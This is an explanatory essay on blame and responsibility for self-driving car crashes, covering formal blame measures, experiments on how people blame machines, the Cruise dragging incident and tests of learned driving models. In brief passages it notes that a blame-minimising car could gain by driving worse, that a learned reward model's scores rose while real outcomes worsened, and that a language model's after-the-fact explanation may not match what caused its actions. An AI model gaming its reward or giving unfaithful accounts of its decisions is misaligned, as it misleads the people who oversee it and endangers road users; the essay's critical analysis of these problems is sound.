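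Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which one agent steers across a grid and a second can override it for a penalty, much as a safety driver can. The second agent's blame was not lowest when its picture of the first was most accurate. They also prove that no method can avoid this problem while assigning all the blame, treating equal contributors equally and giving no blame to those who contributed nothing. Their alternative reduces the problem by leaving some blame unassigned.

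Blame is even harder to calculate when it is uncertain how each party behaves. In one set of tests, calculating blame from a best guess about that behavior tended to assign agents too much. A cautious method never did, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew. An investigator might accept that, on the principle that it is better to let the guilty go than to punish the innocent. It would be a bad feature in a planner, because a car would assign itself little blame when it had little information about the people around it.

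### Avoiding blame and preventing harm

The main objection to this approach is that a car can avoid blame while allowing harm it could prevent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing. The car has a green light, so it may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. A considerate driver would worry at least a little, especially if the pedestrian were a child looking at a phone.

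The fifth rule answers part of the objection. If another road user fails to respond properly and the car has a manoeuvre that would avoid the crash, the car must use it, and it becomes responsible if it does not. Having the right of way is then no defence. But the formal version of the rule is narrow in several respects:

- It applies only once the situation is already dangerous, so it does not require the car to slow down when it first detects a child near the kerb.
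- The manoeuvre must respect the safe distances of everyone else, so the car need not scrape an empty parked car to avoid killing someone.
- It must prevent the collision altogether. A manoeuvre that only makes the collision less severe does not count.

The last of these matters most. Suppose a pedestrian steps out against the red light 15 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car has no room to swerve. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it will still hit the pedestrian, but at 29 km/h instead of 50. That difference in speed could easily determine whether the pedestrian lives. As written, the rule doesn't require the car to brake, because no manoeuvre avoids the crash and a car with priority may otherwise drive normally.

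RSS sets only minimum requirements, and a sensible engineer would build a car that does more. Hasuo describes a design in which a complex planner, possibly a learned one, does most of the driving and a simple controller takes over when the car is about to break an RSS condition. Waymo's onboard checking layer has a similar place in the software. In such a design, a risk term in the planner can make the car slow down for a distracted child long before RSS would require it. However, the simple controller takes over just when a crash is near and any gap in its rules matters most. It should at least brake to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot prevent.

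Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found a different gap by translating some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. RSS checks the car's distance from each other vehicle separately, so it doesn't account for crashes between other vehicles. But a car that brakes repeatedly for no reason can make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. In their logic, failing to refrain from something you could have refrained from is the same as doing it. They conclude that RSS permits a car to facilitate crashes between others.

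The proof covers less than the example suggests, because in this logic a car brings about a crash only if its action makes the crash certain, whatever anyone else does. Pointless braking makes a crash more likely but not certain, since the third driver could have prevented it by keeping a safe gap. The example is still a fair criticism of RSS. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure handles it better because it counts any action that raises the probability of harm to anyone.

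The translation also exposed an ambiguity in the rule about right of way. On one reading, a car must not proceed unless everyone has given way to it. A car skidding on a wet road can't help proceeding, so it could comply only by making everyone else give way, which is absurd. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rewrote the rule so that a car must not proceed if it has no right of way. They then had to add that the drivers as a group must let somebody go, because otherwise all of them could obey the rule and wait for ever. They left out the rules on visibility and avoidable crashes as too vague, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both mathematically.

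Minimising blame is a poor goal for a car. Under RSS, the car can reach zero blame while people get hurt. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it reaches zero only by taking the safest option, whatever the drawbacks. Under the Shapley value, it can lower its share of the blame by driving worse. The useful part of these methods is comparing the car's options and whom each would protect. RSS also includes assumptions about what a car may expect of other people. A calculation of risk lacks these assumptions, and without them the car could not join a busy road.

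### People the car cannot see

Such expectations are hardest to justify when they concern people the car has not detected. But if the car assumed the worst about every hidden spot, it could never pull out past the corner of a building, because another car might be approaching from behind the building at any speed. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, for example that they keep below some maximum speed. Once they come into view, the ordinary rules apply.

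This can leave a crash with nobody responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance on a motorway. The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits that vehicle. The rear driver was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The front driver failed to do so, but was not involved in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is unclear here. The front driver is blameworthy under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because braking earlier would have made the collision less likely.

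A child behind a parked van is the harder case. RSS lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly jump out in front of it, and puts this assumption into practice as a limit on how fast the pedestrian could be moving. Everything then depends on the limit. Suppose the child comes into view 1.5 metres from the car's path and would take T seconds to reach it. To be sure of either stopping in time or getting past first, the car needs a speed of no more than

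v = 2b(T − ρ),

where b is its braking rate and ρ its response time. With emergency braking of 8 m/s² and a response time of half a second, the car can do about 29 km/h if children move at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk. If they jog at 2 m/s, it must slow to 14 km/h. If they run at 3 m/s, no speed is low enough, and the car has to leave more room or accept some risk.

Careful drivers' most common fears include a child running out from behind a van, which does happen. A limit set at walking pace would class the child's behaviour as unreasonable, but one set at running pace would bring traffic on many residential streets almost to a halt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the limit to vary by place, so designers could set it higher outside a school or playground. But a map can't show when a ball will roll out from between two vans, so the car's own software has to recognise that a child may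 be about to follow.

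## How people blame self-driving cars and who answers for them

A driver who kills a child stepping out from behind a van has to face the child's parents, even if the driver's speed was reasonable according to a formula. If the car has no driver, the parents will still blame someone. Psychologists have been running experiments on whom people blame, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame.

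### One act, two agents

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare how people judge a human and a robot facing the same moral choice. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, the agent could sacrifice one person to save several, or do nothing. People more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought a human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

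If the same held on the road, people would blame a company whose cars brake by default when swerving would have saved more lives. Later work gives this limited support. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Komatsu and colleagues found that people thought each choice equally wrong whether a human or a robot made it. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people, who thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

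In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) showed participants sketches of a vehicle on a single-lane road that suddenly meets an obstacle and one, two or five pedestrians. The vehicle can hit the obstacle, which kills the person inside, or hit the pedestrians. Some participants read that a human was driving and others that the car drove itself. They rated what the driver or car did from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

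In the first experiment, with 360 people, the human driver's average rating was 3.64 and the car's was 3.18. The type of driver accounted for about 10% of the variation once other factors were set aside. In the second, with 755 people, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86, and the type of driver accounted for about 6%. People rated the human higher regardless of who died. They also preferred actions that saved more lives, and in the larger experiment this preference was no stronger for the car than for the human. So people seem to apply the same principles to both but rate the car lower.

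In the second experiment, a car with a driving system called "Alina" averaged 3.11, which closed nearly half the gap, although it did exactly what the nameless car did. A company could therefore make its crashes seem more forgivable by giving its cars a friendly name, without making anyone safer.

### Mistakes in hard situations

Most crashes involve a mistake, not a dilemma. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, asked whether people blame a driver less for a mistake made in a difficult situation. Their first study gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. The driver was a human or a machine, and the situation was simple or complex. The second study gave 317 people five stories each and added novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

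People assigned less blame for mistakes in novel or complex situations. In the second study, average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But people blamed machines more than humans in novel and complex situations. One might have expected a different pattern, because a computer reacts quickly and copes well with complexity but struggles with situations it has never met. For simple situations, the comparison between machines and humans was inconclusive in the second study.

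People sometimes blame an expert more than a novice because they expected better of the expert. Franklin and his co-authors could rule this out as the reason their participants blamed the machine more, since the participants thought it more likely than the human to make a mistake. People may instead hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how well they expect machines to perform. In support of this, people who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them more, although trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

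Franklin and colleagues concede that the difference between humans and machines looks small on a 100-point scale. They argue that news coverage and conversation would magnify it, because a slight majority can settle what a community thinks. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

### When a human shares the controls

A person who supervises a self-driving car can attract blame that would otherwise fall on the machine. Awad et al. (2020) studied this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using stories in which a main driver controls the car, a second driver can override the first, and a pedestrian dies. Either driver can be a human or a machine.

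In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. People blame whichever driver made the error. In the first study, making the error added 64 points out of 100 to a driver's blame, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene, so both are at fault. The table shows how much more blame the human received than the machine in these cases. In the first three studies, the numbers combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death.

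| Study | People | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

Only the last study used a nationally representative sample of Americans, and it found the smallest effect. All five studies found an effect in the same direction, but for predicting what a jury would do, a difference of about three points is a better starting estimate than seventeen.

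The presence of a human affected blame more than the table shows. In the second study, a machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian got 75.6 points of blame when driving alone and 59.5 when a human was supervising. A robotaxi without a safety driver has nobody on board to draw that blame away.

Awad and Levine saw the same pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A few seconds before the crash, the software determined that the car should brake, but it didn't, and the backup driver braked too late. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, while the press focused on the distracted driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

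### Where the results conflict

Other studies of shared control disagree. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes research in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human supervising the car. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no difference in blame between humans and machines. Their participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

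These studies conflict partly because they asked different questions. Franklin and his co-authors had each participant judge either a human or a machine, while Awad and Levine had people judge two drivers in one car. People can blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone and less when the two share control. This difference does not explain the result of the Risk Analysis study, which also concerned shared control. That result may depend on what people believed each party had done wrong, which mattered more in Meier's experiments than whether the party was a human or a machine.

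Wording also affects blame. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, described industrial, medical and other accidents identically, except that they called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". The word "robot" raised blame by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale among 145 people and by 0.35 among another 143. People also credited the robot with more ability to plan and control itself. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, the pattern of results reversed when researchers removed words about mental states from their stories and clarified the question. An experimenter who writes that a car "decided" to swerve may therefore influence participants' answers.

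### What invented crashes leave out

In an experiment, the researcher states who made the error, but after a real crash people often argue about this, and the company holds most of the evidence. The typical real crash also differs from those in experiments. *Rise of the machines*, a study of cars that operate without a human fallback, found that they were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

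People may blame a self-driving car's maker even when the car was not at fault. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023) found that, in such crashes, people noticed that nobody in the car was in control, imagined that a human would have found some way to avoid the crash, and concluded that the company was more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car would be. To answer this reasoning, a company would have to show what a good driver could have done, not just that another driver hit its car first.

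There is much less evidence about reactions to real crashes. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) mentions an analysis of social media comments on crashes of automated vehicles, in which people blamed the driving system, the human driver and the publicity around the vehicles. Experimenters would probably not have offered publicity as an option, but blaming it is reasonable if advertising led a driver to stop watching the road. However, people who post comments are not a representative sample, and they react to whatever the news reported.

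News coverage is selective. In the Noema essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) contrasts the attention given to some stalled robotaxis with the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin thinks this double standard leads to more deaths by delaying safer cars. The experiments support the existence of a modest double standard, but they do not show that it is irrational. People may reasonably demand more from one company's software than from a single driver, because a flaw in the software affects a whole fleet.

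### The retribution gap

Being blamed does not make a car blameworthy. If the name "Alina" or the word "robot" can change how people judge a machine, their judgments are not simply tracking what it did. John Danaher, who appeared earlier as a critic of arguments about killer robots, thinks that the mismatch between blame and desert is a problem in itself. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, sets out Danaher's argument, which goes roughly like this:

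1. When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want to punish whoever deserves it.
2. A robot can cause harm but cannot deserve punishment, because it lacks beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons.
3. The people who built it often could not foresee what it would do, so they do not deserve much punishment either.
4. So people will want to punish someone when nobody fits.

The law can make a company pay compensation regardless of fault. But the victim's family may still feel that nobody has answered for the death, and blaming a programmer who could not have anticipated it would feel wrong. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*. It differs from a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is properly responsible for the harm.

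The third premise is weakest when applied to robotaxis. A company that lets its cars pass rows of parked vans at 50 km/h can foresee that some child will eventually run out in front of one, even if no engineer can foresee which child or on which street. As with formal blameworthiness, the test is what the company should have known.

#### Nyholm's answer

The philosopher Sven Nyholm denies that self-driving cars open a responsibility gap. Nyholm regards a car and the people who direct it as collaborators in a hierarchy. The car may do most of the work, but humans set its goals, supervise it, and can stop or update it. Responsibility therefore stays with the humans, and what remains is to find out which of them bears most of it. Nyholm proposes asking:

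- Who supervises or controls the car?
- Who can start it, take over or stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works?

In *‘That’s just weird’*, researchers interviewed 46 experts who had worked on developing, deploying or regulating self-driving cars. Sixteen of them said that a car's fatal decisions come from outside the car. One said, "decisions are not made by AI, they're made by the designers of the AI."

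De Jong agrees that the car does not act independently of people, but replies that Nyholm's questions can have different answers. One person may be able to stop the car, another to update it and a third to watch it. Suppose a man sends his car to the shop, and it crashes on a route that the manufacturer's software chose. The man set the goal and the manufacturer chose the means, but they were not working as a team, so it is hard to call them jointly responsible. If several suppliers wrote the software, the manufacturer's share of the responsibility divides further.

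Making one person in charge, such as the head of the company, answer for every crash does not help. People may find that unfair when nobody at the company could have anticipated the crash, and reducing the penalty to what seems fair may make it too small for the harm. If blame is divided among everyone involved, the small shares may also add up to less than people think a death deserves.

De Jong's objection is strong for a privately owned car but weaker for a robotaxi. The robotaxi company supervises the car, can stop and update it, sets its driving style, monitors the fleet, and employs or hires the people who understand the car. A passenger can usually ask to be let out but controls little else. The answer to nearly all of Nyholm's questions is therefore the company, even if a thousand people inside it each made a small contribution. That closes most of the responsibility gap. A retribution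 gap may remain for people who want to see one guilty person, but wanting one does not mean that such a person exists.

#### Does blaming the car excuse people?

Nyholm's view would matter less in practice if people stopped blaming companies once they could blame the machine. In Dawtry and Callan's first study, participants blamed the manager responsible for safety equally whether the equipment was a "robot" or a "machine", so the extra blame they gave the robot did not reduce the human's. But *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment about legal decisions, found that as AI took a larger part in the decision, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 and ratings of AI responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

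The human's role may explain the difference. In the legal scenarios, the human had less authority as the AI did more, while the manager's duty to keep people safe stayed the same. A robotaxi company is more like the manager. It would be wise to keep that duty visible, because people who hear "the AI made an error" may forget that the company put the AI on the road.

### What users owe

If nobody at the company seems to be the right person to blame, people may blame the person in the car. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, found that people held occupants of fully driverless cars, including robotaxi passengers, more responsible for a crash than passengers in an ordinary taxi. Participants thought the occupants should have foreseen what could happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control. The result held for both Chinese and South Korean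 participants.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why such blame can be unjust. They consider a rule that requires the user to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The rule is legitimate if it prevents crashes, as it might while the technology is immature. But as cars improve, the user needs to intervene less often. They cite German figures of one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would average one about every 97 years, and few people can stay alert for something so rare.

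They argue that blaming people for failing to intervene is a form of defamation if those people could not in practice have intervened in time. The state would be announcing that someone killed a person through inattention when the accused never had a real chance to prevent the death. This is also the best argument against putting a safety driver in a car mainly so somebody can take the blame.

They think users still owe something, because anyone who travels by car puts others at risk. Eight of the experts interviewed for *All things equal* made the related argument that an occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling" and a pedestrian has not, so the car should do everything it can to avoid harming people outside it.

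Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin compare two ways of holding users responsible for this risk. The first puts the whole burden on whoever was using the car when it crashed, much as people blame a careless driver far more if a child happens to be in the way. But that user did the same thing as every other user and was just unlucky. The second, which they prefer, shares the cost among all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on distance travelled. A robotaxi company that pays for its crashes can already spread the cost across its passengers through fares. Sharing the cost does not settle who should explain what happened or apologize for it.

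### Answering for a crash

Communication is the element of Malle and Scheutz's five-part account of moral competence that a car most obviously lacks, but it can still be a design requirement for the car and the organisation together. After a crash, someone has to be able to establish what the car did, explain why, admit what was wrong and change it.

#### Records and reasons

Speed and braking data show what a car did but not why. To explain why it crossed a solid line, the company needs a record of what the car had detected, which other paths it considered and how it scored them. For the parked van, this record might show that the planner predicted a minute's wait, found the opposing lane clear, and rated crossing above waiting. Investigators could then check each entry against the camera images.

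A network trained end to end may contain no such list of options. Engineers can instead replay the recorded scene in simulation and change one detail at a time. If the car passed too close to a cyclist, they could make the cyclist wobble more, or remove the vehicle behind, and see which change would have made the self-driving car leave more room. This is more trustworthy than having a language model describe the drive afterwards, because a description can be fluent without matching what caused the car to steer as it did.

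People also need to recognise that the reasons justify the decision. *AI in the Sky* compared judgments of a human drone pilot with judgments of artificial agents facing the same decision about a missile strike. People applied the same norms to all of them, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch. But they blamed the human and the artificial agents differently, apparently because they could more easily see the human as part of a social structure that could justify the decision. A bus driver can similarly say that company policy required waiting for a passenger. For a car to have that kind of justification, the company has to publish its policies, such as when the car may cross a solid line, before a crash happens, because a policy that first appears afterwards looks like an excuse.

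#### Fault and correction

To admit fault, a company needs a standard that it did not choose after seeing the evidence. Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, a car with a green light may be blameless when it hits a pedestrian who steps out against a red one. The car might still have been able to slow down earlier, and an honest account of the crash would include both facts.

Companies sometimes promise a correction without admitting fault. De Jong describes two crashes from 2016. In February, a Google self-driving car collided with a bus. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Both companies promised to improve their software. Google also accepted partial responsibility, but Tesla stressed that customers must assume "control and responsibility".

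A correction also requires showing that the update works. If the company says its cars will now slow down for children beside parked vans, it should test this in places other than the street where the crash happened and report whether it worked.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

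Cruise had recordings of all this. Its public statement described the other driver and said that its own car had braked hard, but neither the statement nor Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the car moved off again, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but that the internet connection was faulty in some meetings and staff had not described the dragging in words.

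California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Most of what Cruise said at first was true, and a human driver had caused the first impact. If Cruise had described the dragging that night, the argument would have been about a serious fault in a pull-over routine, which engineers can fix. By leaving it out, the company made its honesty the issue. Better logging would not have helped, because the people who decided what to say about the recordings were at fault.

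The car itself failed in a different way, by pulling over with a woman underneath it. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor bump, but here the software needed to detect that the woman's location was unknown and keep the car still until someone had checked.

### The car, the operator or the company

In the first minute after a crash, only the car is there to respond. It should stay put if anyone could be under or near it, turn on its hazard lights, call for help and preserve its records. A short spoken message that help is coming would be more useful than an apology. The car will not feel the resentment that makes apologizing hard for a person, and the experiment with "Alina" suggests that a humanlike voice might make people judge less harshly without giving them any reason to.

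A remote operator can do what the car cannot, such as asking an injured person where they are hurt or telling a police officer whether the car will move. This works only if there are enough operators. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, as Slotkin recounts, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights faster than its staff could respond. An operator sees the scene through the car's cameras and knows no more than the passengers about why the planner did what it did. Companies should not ask operators to explain a crash, or let them become the next moral crumple zone.

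The company has to explain what the car did, admit fault and correct the problem, because only the company can find out why the car acted as it did and change every other car. But the company also has the strongest motive to leave things out, so an outside investigator needs the original records rather than the company's selection.

The same applies to deciding which crashes need an explanation. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman reports that some supporters of robotaxis want safety comparisons to count only crashes that were the robotaxi's fault, and argues that this measure is too easily misleading when used alone. If a company had to account only for crashes it considered its own fault, Cruise could have blamed the human driver and said nothing more.

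## Learned driving models and tests of their moral reasoning

A regulator can read the priorities that engineers write into a rulebook or risk formula, such as a ranking or a numerical weight. A network that learns to drive from recordings of people has no explicit priorities to inspect, and it picks up the drivers' bad habits along with their good ones. Engineers can remove bad driving from the training data, but only the kinds they think to look for.

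The recordings also omit the drivers' reasons. NVIDIA, which develops driving models, acknowledges in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that imitation is "only a proxy for the true training goal", which is to pursue what the expert driver was pursuing. A recording of someone slowing down outside a school might show children, a warning sign and a speed bump, but not which of them made the driver slow down, so the network has to infer it.

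### Models that write down a reason

One response is to have the model generate a written reason before it steers. Developers call such systems vision-language-action models, because they take camera images as input and output both text and a path for the car. Waymo built an early one, EMMA, on Google's Gemini model. According to *CLAP* (2026), EMMA uses only camera images and text instructions, and handles perception, prediction and planning together.

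NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns images from several cameras, along with the car's recent motion, into tokens, the units that language models process.
2. A vision-language model reads the tokens and writes a "chain of causation", a sentence that links a driving decision to its cause. It might write that the car will nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right side.
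3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it into a series of accelerations and curves.
4. The software converts these into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, which cover roughly the next six seconds.

The sentence is supposed to guide the path, but *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert draws on everything the first network has processed, including the images and the car's motion. The action expert could therefore produce a sensible path without using the sentence.

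To teach the model useful sentences, NVIDIA needed better examples than existing datasets offered. Some examples in those datasets called for caution without naming a decision, listed sunny weather as a cause, or included events from later in the video that the driver could not have known about. NVIDIA combined automatic labelling with human work to tie each decision to evidence visible at the time. It trained the model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that another AI model graded as good and paths that matched the stated reasons. This second stage raised the reasoning score by 45% and the consistency between reasons and paths by 37%. In simulation, the finished model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only predicted paths.

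Engineers can also give a driving system values in words. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then condensed these into ten principles such as benevolence, propriety and moderation. They prepared 135 example scenes that apply the principles to driving. In a motorway simulator, their system looks up the three scenes most like the current one, and a language model uses them to decide whether to change lanes, speed up or slow down.

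The system completed 93%, 86% and 72% of its runs in three increasingly difficult traffic settings, beating the best rival by 8 to 25 percentage points. But a run counts as a success if the car makes 30 decisions without a collision, so the result is evidence about safety and provides little evidence about whether the car treated other drivers with any more propriety.

### Learning from people's judgements

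A system can also learn from how people judge driving instead of how they drive. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to unavoidable crashes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method AI companies also use to train chatbots.

The Ethical Decision Head is a small network designed to be added to a car's ordinary driving software. It overrides that software only when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It cannot choose to brake, although braking would still soften the impact.

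The training has four stages:

1. The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each possible path.
2. Two people from a college, neither of whom had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics, compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethical one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to score manoeuvres so that the scores predicted these choices.
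4. The head practised over two million steps and learned to choose manoeuvres that earn a high reward.

The third stage uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two manoeuvres, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If swerving scores 1.0 and staying on course scores 0.2, the model predicts that a rater will prefer swerving 69% of the time. In the fourth stage, this learned score makes up 70% of the weight in the reward, and fixed safety constraints make up the rest.

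The researchers then compared the head's choices with a utilitarian answer key, which selects whichever action injures the fewest pedestrians. After training on human feedback, the head matched the key in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When they trained it on a hand-designed reward instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They also wrote a Kantian key, in which the correct answer is to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. The head learned this easily, but the researchers point out that a program that ignored its input would do just as well.

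Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the head faithfully learned ethics as humans live it. Noise or quirks in the raters' preferences could explain the results at least as well. Swerving left was the correct utilitarian answer in half of the scenarios, but the head trained on feedback never swerved left, although it did swerve right. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction doesn't obviously explain that difference. The researchers also report that the reward model's scores levelled off while the real outcomes kept getting worse, which they attribute to overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences. They acknowledge that two raters are too few to distinguish a common moral view from individual quirks.

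The study involved no driving, even in simulation. Each scenario is a single decision based on a list of numbers, chosen to match what the CARLA driving simulator provides. The researchers have not yet trained the driving model that the head would override. The numbers also include the exact count of pedestrians in each path, which a real car may not know.

Even with a much larger version, the designers would still make a moral choice when they decide whose preferences to collect and which pairs to show the raters. A regulator who wanted to examine that choice would have to study the raters and the pairs, which is harder than reading a weight.

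### Meaningful human control

Checking a learned model requires a standard that doesn't depend on reading its code. One candidate is *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it precisely through two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons relevant to a decision. The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace responsibility for the outcome to human agents.

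Tracking is close to reason-responsiveness, but the reasons must belong to particular people, such as the cyclist, the passenger or the authority that painted the line. A driverless car satisfies tracking if it responds to these reasons, and the presence of an inattentive supervisor does not guarantee that a car will do so.

Suryana's (2026) Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, turns both conditions into an engineering programme. It starts with the expert interviews about overtaking a cyclist and their thirteen categories of reasons, then translates reasons into quantities that software can calculate. It also adds a supervisory layer that scores the paths an existing planner proposes. Engineers can then make a car respond to a cyclist's discomfort, for example, without designing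 a new controller.

Suryana also asks how to tell whether a car is under such control. In simulator experiments, data on people's driving captured some aspects of tracking, but behaviour alone could not reveal tracing. This makes sense, because who must answer for a crash depends on how companies and the law assign duties, which the car's movements don't show. Suryana doesn't expect complete success. One of the propositions attached to the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

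The supervisory layer scores several candidate paths, so it has nothing to compare when a model returns only one decision for each scene. To test such a model, researchers have to change the scene and see whether the decision changes.

### Testing a model behind a cyclist

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1, a general-purpose vision-language model from OpenAI that newer models had already surpassed. The scene comes from a video of a Tesla that followed a cyclist for a long time on a narrow road with double solid lines. The model received a simulated view from the driver's seat and a list of facts, such as the cyclist's speed. It had to choose whether to follow or overtake the cyclist, and explain its choice. Because its answers vary, the researchers repeated the question 30 times under each condition.

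The researchers first tested whether giving the model reasons would change its decision. When they told it only that it was making decisions for an automated car, every version stayed behind the cyclist every time. They then added a policy based on the thirteen categories, under which the model was to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other considerations, including legality, against one another. With this policy, the largest version overtook in 20 of 30 runs. It overtook in all 30 when they also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest version overtook in at most 11 runs.

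The policy clearly influenced the decision. But the researchers always supplied all thirteen reasons together, so the result does not show which ones mattered. The experiment also partly tests instruction following, since a model that has just been told that legality is one consideration among several will be more likely to cross a solid line.

Next, the researchers tried the largest version in three scenes, with the instruction to compare both options.

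| Scene | Overtook, explanation of any length | Overtook, explanation of a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind, nothing oncoming | 40% | 3% |

When it could explain itself at length, the model overtook more often with a car coming towards it than on an empty road. The researchers describe the 93% as strong agreement with expert judgement, but the experts interviewed accepted overtaking only if the opposite lane was clear. A gap of 8.5 seconds may well be long enough, since human drivers often leave less, but an oncoming car can't be a reason to overtake.

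#### Which reasons made a difference

The main experiment always included an oncoming car. The researchers varied how far away it was, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following the cyclist, and how much the model could write. This gave 120 combinations and 3,600 answers. They used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each factor relative to a baseline case with an oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, no car waiting behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following, and no limit on the explanation.

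| Change to the starting case | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Explanation of a few sentences | 0.2% |

The first figure is the regression's estimate, but the model in fact almost never overtook when an oncoming car was 1.7 seconds away.

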